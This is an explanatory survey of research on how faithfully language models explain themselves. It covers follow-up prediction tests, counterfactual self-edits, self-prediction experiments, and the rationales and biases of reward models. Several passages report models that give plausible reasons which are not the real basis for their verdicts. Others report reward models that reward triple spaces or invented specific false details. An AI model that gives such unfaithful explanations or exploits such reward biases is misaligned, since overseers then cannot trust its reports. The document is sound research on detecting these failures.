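A follow-up question is a poor test of an explanation if it is so similar to the original that the judge can predict the answer without the explanation, or so different that the explanation no longer applies. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed the follow-up record to differ from the original in one, three and then five details.

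Distant questions can also test the model's knowledge instead of its explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the judge has to know how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't include.

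Hong and Roth tried seven kinds of follow-up question in January. Three language models wrote one kind each, and the other four came from controlled changes such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. People gained 6 points on questions with an added fact and lost 2 on those written by GPT-3.5, but these differences are uncertain because there were only 100 predictions for each kind. The language-model judges' gains also varied with the kind of question, and the kinds that worked best for the weaker judge were not always best for the stronger one.

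Their second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), shows how much the result can depend on what else the judge sees. In June, they had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and used another question about the same passage as the follow-up. They compared the models' own explanations with feature attributions, which a program produces by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. A template then turned these attributions into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation. The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

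| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before it answers | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Model's explanation after it answers | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The judge's instructions, as Hong and Roth print them, include the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage can therefore help simply by giving the judge missing text. This may be part of why written reasoning appears to explain a model far better than an explanation added afterwards. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had written in its reasoning that the passage mentions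 only an Office of Western Medicine. This gave the judge information about the passage but little about how the model works, yet the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

The missing passage can't fully explain these results. The rewritten evidence kept much of the content of the quoted sentences but hardly helped. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage gave a gain of only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. The results also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from the model's reasoning was still 17.9.

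### Would any sensible explanation have helped as much?

An explanation could help a judge because it contains facts about the subject or describes what most models would do. To separate these effects from information about the particular model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from a different family. The judge still had to predict the original model's answers. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models of each family.

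| Models to predict | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

About nine tenths of the gain remained after the exchange. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the part that was lost, which was statistically significant in every family, and conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of this advantage may come from a model's hidden reasoning, which it can consult when it explains an answer. However, the Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

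In June, Hong and Roth kept the explanation the same but changed which model the judge had to predict. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. So roughly three quarters of the gain came from information that applied to all three models.

In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. After training, the models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversation. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models in the narrower task of predicting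 the effect of a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or that a broader task may need more training data.

If the difference in this control is small, the gain is weak evidence that a model's explanation is based on access to its own decision process, because a well-informed outsider could have written nearly as good an explanation. The explanations may still be correct. If two models both base their predictions on a patient's chest pain, either can correctly explain the other's answer.

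The control is more informative when the two models answer the follow-up question differently, because if they answer alike, either explanation might lead to the right prediction. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The employee in the follow-up question had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five judges predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

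## Self-explanations: can the model write an input that changes its answer?

A model can also explain an answer by showing an input that it would have answered differently. If it turns down a loan application, for example, it can rewrite the application with a higher income and state that it would approve this version. The edited application is then the explanation, and the model is its own writer. Researchers test such edits as follows:

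1. The model answers a question about an input x.
2. The researchers ask it to edit x so that its answer would change, usually to one they name. Call the result x′.
3. They open a new conversation, which contains neither the first answer nor the request, and ask the original question about x′.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe an early version of this check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In their example, Llama 2 70B rejected an applicant for a senior software job. When asked to edit the résumé so that its answer would be yes, it changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS", and in a new conversation it accepted the edited résumé. In the original conversation, the model might have said yes only because the researchers had just requested a yes. Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model may not need to know anything about itself to pass. If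 it judges and edits résumés much as people do, its edits will usually work.

### Validity and minimality

An edit is *valid* if the model gives the requested answer to x′ in the new conversation, and *minimal* if no smaller edit would have worked. To measure the size of an edit, researchers can use inputs that come from a table, with p features such as age and education. One simple measure, Gower's distance, is the average change across the features, each divided by that feature's range:

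d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The distance d(x, x′) is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite ends of every feature. The *excess distance* of a valid edit x′ is d(x, x′) − d(x, x*), where x* is the input nearest to x for which the model gives the other answer.

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 from their age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate). It answers yes exactly when the person is at least 30 and has at least a bachelor's degree (level 21). For a 25-year-old with a high-school diploma (level 16), it answers no. The nearest person who gets a yes is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, at a distance of ½ (5/79 + 5/23) = 0.140.

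| Edited person | Distance | Answer changes? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, associate's degree (level 20) | 0.119 | No | – |
| 30, bachelor's degree (level 21) | 0.140 | Yes | 0 |
| 45, master's degree (level 22) | 0.257 | Yes | 0.117 |
| 60, doctorate (level 24) | 0.395 | Yes | 0.255 |

The first edit is misleading because it implies that an associate's degree is enough. The last one is valid but hardly informative. A model could reach 100% validity without being able to locate its own decision boundary, by offering the 60-year-old with a doctorate whenever its first answer was no and a 17-year-old with no schooling whenever it was yes.

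Excess distance can also mislead on its own, because researchers average it over valid edits only. A model that always raised the age by one year would have an average excess distance of zero, even though it would succeed only with 29-year-olds who already have the degree.

### Edits that are too large or too small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties for seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They built three datasets, each with 1,600 to 1,936 records covering every combination of a few features. One was the income data used above, another described houses by area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the third described patients who might have heart disease. Each model answered the question for every record, so the researchers could look up its answer to any edit and the nearest record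 with the other answer.

In one kind of request, they asked only for an edit that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such edit, gave the distance formula, and said that the revision should "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Dataset and request | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Edits that were exactly minimal |
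|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income, smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices, any edit | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices, smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease, any edit | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

With the first request, the models changed the input more than they needed to. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it gave the same answer, the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

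With the second request, most edits stopped short of the boundary. The low excess distances in those rows make the edits look better than they were, because the edits that crossed the boundary were mainly to records already close to it. The scores also don't show how far short the failed edits fell.

No model did well on all three datasets. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity for minimal edits on income, at 67%, but reached only 18% on house prices, where o3 was best with 40%. Mayne and colleagues also tried 20 rewordings of each request on Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced edits that were both valid and minimal.

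### Mathematics problems and the first conversation

Models do not always produce valid edits. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). On sentences from movie reviews, 42% to 99% of the edits were valid, depending on the model. On grade-school mathematics problems, they added a number between 1 and 10 to the model's first answer and asked the model to revise the problem so that its answer would be the sum. Only 0% to 13% of these edits were valid.

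In one problem, a man puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. To make the answer 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, when it should have changed them to 3.5. The correct answer to its new problem is 2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation.

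A result like this is, by itself, weak evidence about self-knowledge. The model has to design a problem with a particular answer and later solve it, and here it got both parts wrong. The researchers also asked for the answer alone, without written working, which makes mistakes more likely. A model that solves half of such problems correctly would reach a validity of only about 50%, even if it wrote every problem perfectly. Success here also requires one specific number, whereas any change of answer counts on a yes-or-no question.

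Dehghanighobadi and colleagues then tested the same edits with the first answer and the request still in the context. Validity on the mathematics problems rose to between 17% and 86%, with Mistral Small 24B rising from 0% to 86%. The revised problems were the same, so the most likely explanation is that the model repeated the number from the request. Keeping the earlier conversation can also lower validity. On everyday decisions such as whether to grant a loan, validity for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33% to 9%.

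They also asked the model to name the words behind its answer and then change only those, with mixed results. Mistral Small's validity on the mathematics problems rose to 74% in a new conversation but fell to 1% in the old one. All the other models showed the opposite pattern, so the table may have these two figures swapped.

### Larger models

In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified movie reviews as positive or negative and decided whether one text follows from another, then made minimal edits to change their own answers. The researchers scored the edits in three ways:

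- The *flip rate* is the share of edits that change the answer, which is validity for a two-way choice.
- *Closeness* is 1 minus the edit distance between the two texts, divided by the length of the longer one.
- *Overlap* is the share of the changes that fall on words which people had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family under the plainest instructions.

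| Task and models | Flip rate | Closeness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama 1B and 70B | 3%, 82% | 0.50, 0.88 | 33%, 44% |
| Reviews, Qwen 1.5B and 72B | 17%, 94% | 0.61, 0.78 | 29%, 54% |
| Whether a text follows, Llama 1B and 70B | 22%, 87% | 0.75, 0.78 | 24%, 49% |
| Whether a text follows, Qwen 1.5B and 72B | 53%, 94% | 0.76, 0.77 | 32%, 49% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher and an overlap about 3 points higher. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gain in the 2026 results comes below that size. Between Qwen's 32B and 72B models, the flip rate rose by 2 points on reviews and fell by 1 point on the other task.

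Closeness is also a weaker measure than excess distance. Nobody can list every possible movie review, so the nearest one that would change the answer is unknown. An edit with a closeness of 0.88 changes about an eighth of the text, which may be far more than necessary. An edit that changes nothing has the maximum closeness of 1.

The overlap scores suggest that larger models edit more of the words that people consider important. But the models could do this by knowing which words make a review positive or negative, without knowing how they make their own decisions. Replacing "dull" with "engaging", for example, would probably change any competent model's answer. The instructions also asked for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without saying that the classifier was the model itself.

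Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the decisive words first and then edit only those. This gave the best overlap in 15 of 20 settings and the best closeness in 15 of 20, but it didn't consistently improve the flip rate. For the largest Qwen model on reviews, overlap rose from 54% to 60% while the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%, so edits that look more sensible to people can be less likely to change the model's answer.

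### Why a reader can succeed where the model fails

In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations helped judges predict the models' answers to questions on subjects including income and heart disease. In the 2025 study, most minimal edits on those two subjects failed. The 2026 models were newer, which may explain part of the difference. The two tests also require very different levels of precision.

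Suppose the income model's explanation leads a reader to think that an associate's degree, level 20, is enough for a high income. If the follow-up questions cover people over 30 at all 24 levels of education equally often, the reader is wrong only about those with an associate's degree, or 4% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake when it edits, it raises everyone with less education to an associate's degree, and every edit fails. If it placed the boundary one level too high, every edit would work, but none would be minimal.

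A reader therefore needs to know only that older and better educated people tend to get a "yes", while making a minimal edit requires knowing exactly where the answer changes. The 2026 study made precision matter even less by grouping numbers into ranges, such as ages between 40 and 50, whereas the 2025 income data used single years.

A model can also write a valid edit that doesn't help a reader much. The 60-year-old with a doctorate doesn't show whether age, education or both made the difference. Even a minimal edit describes only one point on the boundary. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses loan applicants who draw wider conclusions from such an edit. They may assume that small further changes won't undo the approval, or that more of the same change can only help, but either assumption can be false for a complex model. A bank's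 model could approve an income of $60,000 and refuse one of $62,000, and a correct edit to $60,000 would then mislead an applicant who expects a raise.

### Missing self-knowledge or poor editing?

An edit may fail because the model can't predict where its decision boundary is, because it can't write the edit it needs, or because the boundary is too unstable for any edit to work reliably. Mayne and colleagues tested the last possibility with 50 rewordings of the income question. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings, so instability explains few of the failures.

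They then tested whether models could use the distance formula by asking them which of four houses was nearest to a given one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, and the others 58% to 72%. The reasoning models still wrote poor minimal edits, so arithmetic was not their main problem.

The researchers read 30 examples of the written reasoning of one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B. In these, it never tried to predict its own answer to a possible edit, and it often wrote as though the boundary belonged to another model that it could not examine. When the researchers instructed it to predict its answer to each possible edit before choosing one, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions looked wrong. For these tables, missing self-knowledge seems to explain the low validity better than poor editing does.

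A more direct way to separate the two is to have someone else write the edit and ask the model whether it would change the answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes both writing edits and predicting their effects in one benchmark. A model that judges other people's edits well but writes bad ones has an editing problem. In one example, a short misleading statement added to a mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same, and poor editing can't be the cause of that error because neither model was asked to write the edit.

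Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting no change, from the model's score. By this measure, current models have some, but limited, skill at predicting themselves, and several of the strongest models did worse than smaller ones on this task. Training improved the overall score in three families of open models. The researchers don't consistently attribute this improvement to introspection, since a model can also learn from examples how it tends to behave.

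Giving another model the same editing task is the natural control for a self-written edit. Let V(A, B) be the validity of the edits that model A writes to change model B's answers. It isn't enough to compare V(A, A) with V(B, A), because A may simply be the better editor. With both models editing for both, the advantage of editing for oneself is

½ [V(A, A) − V(B, A) + V(B, B) − V(A, B)]

Suppose model A's edits work 60% of the time on A and 55% on B, while model B's edits work 50% of the time on B and 45% on A. On A's answers alone, self-knowledge appears to give A a 15-point advantage. But A's edits also beat B's by 5 points on B's answers, so the formula gives an advantage from self-knowledge of ½ (15 − 5) = 5 points. The other 10 points come from A's better editing. Both models should make edits of the same size, because otherwise the one that changes more will usually have the higher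 success rate.

Even a real advantage could have a simpler cause than introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. Critics found that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would suggest. The control should therefore include a closely related model, such as another version from the same family. Karvonen and colleagues swapped models in this way for predictions and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise found that the twelve models it covers predicted their own behaviour no better than one could from a general description of AI agents.

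Researchers also need to know whether an edit changed the correct answer or only the model's answer. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for edited training data. If a movie review really has become positive, every good classifier should change its answer, so researchers learn nothing specific about this model from a successful edit. An edit is more informative if it changes the answer of the model that wrote it but not the answers of other models. Having a language model check the correct answer is risky, since even the best automatic judges in that study differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average.

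Information about the boundary does help. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models edit texts to change the answer of a separate, much smaller classifier, and revise the edits that failed using feedback. On news articles, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 42% of the time with a single attempt and 90% with several rounds of feedback. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts, but feedback worked considerably better than retrying without it. The edited articles were also less similar to the originals (0.53 compared with 0.71), so part of the improvement came from larger edits.

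For someone who can query the model, the simplest remedy is to test each edit before relying on it. An edit that changes the answer shows how the model behaves, whether or not the model could predict the change. In the August 2026 study of unexpected behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues had an outside model run 5 to 15 such experiments on each case, at a cost of about $1 to $2.

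## Reward models: agreeing with recorded preferences and rewriting responses

Reward models come in two forms, which need different kinds of explanation. A *generative reward model* reads two responses to the same prompt, writes a critique of them as its rationale, and picks the better one. A *scoring model* reads one response and returns only a number, so someone else has to describe what it rewards, for example "answers with numbered steps".

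Scoring models usually learn from recorded pairs in which people marked the better response. If the model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, its prediction is

P(people prefer the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

and training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices likely. Only differences between scores have a meaning. A difference of 1 predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2.5 predicts 92%.

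Recognition tests use pairs of responses with recorded preferences. For a rationale, researchers compare its verdict and reasons with those people gave. For an outside description, a judge picks the response that fits the description better, and researchers check whether the reward model preferred the same response. In a generative test, a writer adds the described attribute to a response or removes it, and researchers measure how much the reward changes.

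### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs with people's preferences and written reasons. RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave flawed critiques for 44% of its correct verdicts, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a model says that two answers about the causes of the French Revolution are both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

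The same mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, where invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right number. A verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

To check their grading method, Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, it agreed with the labels 92% of the time. Without the human critique, it agreed only 73% of the time, and GPT-5 mini only 49%. Language models are therefore unreliable at spotting a flawed critique unless they have a good one to compare it with.

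The size of the problem depends on the reference and the grader. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report a rate of only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs from the same collection. They define two scores:

spurious correctness = (correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons) / (all correct verdicts)

fidelity = (correct verdicts whose rationale matches the reference reasons) / (all pairs)

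Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct verdict on 78.4% of pairs, so its fidelity was about 0.784 × (1 − 0.124), or 69%. Gemini 3 Pro merged the human reviews into one reference rationale for each pair and also did the grading. It had the lowest spurious correctness of any model, at 5.6%. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators, but a model may still more easily match references that it wrote itself.

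Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the human reasons a model finds. They split each human review into separate reasons and have the model list its five most important ones. Another language model then scores how well each human reason matches each of the model's reasons, from 0 to 1. With nₖ human reasons for pair k, and Sₖ for the highest total that any one-to-one matching can reach,

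rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

The one-to-one rule stops a single vague reason from counting several times.

In one case, the prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance. People preferred the second response and gave four reasons: the first response left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 found three of the four reasons and scored 0.75. o3-mini scored 0 because it praised the emoji and clear labels, and it noted that the second response mentioned the limit but didn't count any characters itself.

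The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. A model can have a good reason that no reviewer wrote down, so a low recovery rate doesn't mean its judgement was wrong. Differences between models with similar accuracy are more informative. The verdicts of o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower.

### Training on reasons

Generative reward models usually learn from verdicts alone. In February 2026, both of these groups changed the training reward to require a sound rationale as well as a correct verdict. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict, 0 or 1, by an average precision similar to the one used for purity, which is higher when the model lists the reasons that match people's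 first. If people gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, a correct verdict earns (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
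| Spurious correctness of Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Correct verdicts of Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in both studies. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With their combined reward, that share fell below 0.1%. On the creative writing data, which came from other annotators, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline and added little improvement.

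Adding reasons to the training also improved verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% and a larger Qwen model's from 75.7% to 82.0%. Wang, Wang and colleagues used much the same method, rewarding similarity to human critiques, and report that their 7B model's average over seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 64.8%. The seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to 2 points than 3.

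Lai and colleagues then trained two copies of the same language model, called the *policy*, each with a different reward model. The two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks. The one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 59%, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

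The paper also reports that fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with the policies' average benchmark score, compared with 0.37 for the accuracy of verdicts. Much of this gap seems to come from one reward model, RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models for which the paper lists final policy scores, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy is much more useful than the first comparison suggests.

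### A sound reason may not be the real one

A model can reach a verdict in one way and then write down the reason a person would probably give, so agreement with human reasons does not show that the stated reason produced the verdict. Lai and colleagues relied on this ability for two of their three test collections, which had no human reviews. They told Gemini 3 Pro which response was better and had it write the reference rationale.

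Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for its reasons and not for its verdicts. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, so good reasons don't guarantee a verdict that fits them.

A rationale can also differ from the human one and still correctly explain the model's choice. Lai and colleagues describe a reward model that compares two replies to someone whose presentation went badly. Its rationale gives the bulleted list as the reason for preferring the first reply, whereas the reference rationale gives the reply's empathy. The model's rationale counts as spurious, but if the model does favour lists, it is a correct explanation of a bad preference. Training the model to match human reasons could teach it to write about empathy while still deciding by the list. To find out whether the list determines the verdict, researchers would have to turn it into a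 paragraph and see whether the verdict changes. The better policies in both February studies suggest that the verdicts improved, but they don't show what any particular verdict was based on.

### Rewriting along fixed attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) applies rewriting to reward models, using 15 attributes that include clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and edits around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that leaves it unchanged is a *semifactual*. An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of pairs in which its rewrite reverses the preference.

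In one pair of responses, the first declined to reveal who owned a phone number and the second tried to find out. Two reward models both preferred the first, so comparing their verdicts would not have distinguished them. One model reversed its preference when GPT-4o rewrote that response to be less appropriate, relevant or assertive, among other changes. The other reversed only for the rewrites that targeted sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that only the second model's preference was based on privacy.

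The flip rate depends on how far apart the original scores are. If a rewrite always lowers the reward by 1, it reverses the preference when the two responses differ by 0.5 but not when they differ by 3. A model could therefore appear insensitive to an attribute only because the scores in the test pairs were far apart. Measuring the change in reward avoids this problem and can also reveal effects that don't reverse a preference. One reward model scored a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights higher after GPT-4o added disrespectful language to it.

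### Searching for biases

A fixed list cannot include attributes that nobody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose them. For an attribute A, let y₁ and y₀ be two versions of a response to prompt x, one with the attribute and one without it. The *bias strength* is the average difference in reward r,

B(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

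They also measure the share of pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human reviewer, prefers y₁, with ties counting half. The attribute is a bias if B(A) is above 0 and Claude's share is below 0.5. The search goes as follows:

1. Generate prompts on one topic, sample responses from several open models and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model the responses to a prompt with their scores, and ask which attributes are more common in the high-scoring ones.
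3. Rewrite responses with and without each attribute, and compute both measures.
4. Keep the attributes with the best combinations of a high bias strength and a low share for Claude. Ask a language model for variations on them and repeat step 3.
5. Test the survivors on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a widely used benchmark for reward models. Seventeen attributes from 7 of the 20 topics reached a final test on unseen prompts, and 10 of the 17 were significant on both measures.

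The strangest change that raised the reward was putting three spaces between words. The first proposal was spelling errors, because a sampled response contained a typo, and these lowered the reward by 0.40. The next, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Both were kept because Claude disliked them so strongly. The third proposal, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and Claude preferred them in only 3% of pairs. The effect appeared on many conversational topics, but not all.

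On questions about invented events, the search found that the model rewarded a quotation attributed to a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a wider pattern, so they wrote a broader description by hand, covering any specific false details that were not obviously wrong. The broader description had a bias strength of 2.52, while Claude preferred the responses with false details only 16% of the time. So the search's original description was correct but too narrow.

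The strength of a bias also depends on the prompts. Formatting a response as a list had an effect of 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts and 2.30 for requests for how-to guides, so "rewards lists" describes this model correctly on how-to requests but not in general.

To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted biases. They gave one copy of a reward model a bonus for an easily detected feature, such as opening with "Sure", and gave a second copy, which took Claude's place, an equal penalty. They also added random noise to both scores. The language model in step 2 often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, so it seems to propose whatever feature stands out in the text, whether or not that feature predicts the score. It did best when some responses had the feature and others lacked it. It can't propose a feature that appears in no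 sample, although later variations might reach it, as happened with the spaces. Each condition had only ten attempts, so the success rates are rough.

### When the rewriter changes too much

These measurements depend on each rewrite changing only the attribute in question. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail badly, using film reviews with typos added to those that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect the reward, but GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, despite instructions to change nothing else. When it rewrote one review to begin with a consonant, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The reward model appears to penalise beginning with a vowel by 2 points, when it actually penalises typos.

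To fix this, they rewrite the response a second time, restoring its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review again began with a vowel, had no typos and also scored −5.6. The estimated effect is then −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct.

To see why this works, let the attribute add a to the reward, and let everything else about the response contribute s before a rewrite and s′ after one. For a response that has the attribute:

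- one rewrite gives (a + s) − s′ = a + (s − s′)
- two rewrites give (a + s′) − s′ = a

RATE reverses the order of subtraction for responses without the attribute and averages over both kinds of response. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words, the estimates from single rewrites and from the recorded reviews fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

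The side effects cancel only if they are the same on average in both directions and add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. If GPT-4o added headings whenever it made a response more helpful and removed them whenever it made one less helpful, the effect of headings would remain in the estimate.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy partly address this problem by rewriting each response twice, once to add the attribute and once to remove it, so that side effects common to both rewrites cancel. But if a response already has the attribute, the rewriter may leave it almost unchanged when asked to add it, and the comparison is then close to comparing the original response with a single rewrite.

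### Explanations trained on rewrites

*SAEExplainer* trained a model to write feature labels that score well on a generative test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) did something similar for reward models. Its explainer reads a pair of responses and describes behaviours that could account for the difference in reward, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". It first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. A writer then adds each described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce descriptions that pass than ones that fail.

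He et al. scored the same descriptions with both kinds of test. The table shows results for the scoring model FsfairX on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions for each pair. In the recognition test, the judge chooses which response fits the description, so guessing succeeds 50% of the time.

| Source of the descriptions | Recognition | Adding raises the reward | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
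| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B), imitation only | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B), trained on rewrites | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The first two sources tie on recognition, but GPT-4o's descriptions pass the rewriting test far more often. A broad attribute such as "clarity" may fit the better response in most pairs but be too vague for a writer to work out which change would raise the reward.

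Like SAGE, the trained explainer has an advantage on the generative test, although a different writer produced the rewrites used to train it. The rise in recognition from 73.6% to 91.6% is therefore better evidence that the descriptions improved. Still, more than half of its descriptions fail in at least one direction, even though any change of the right sign counts as a pass.

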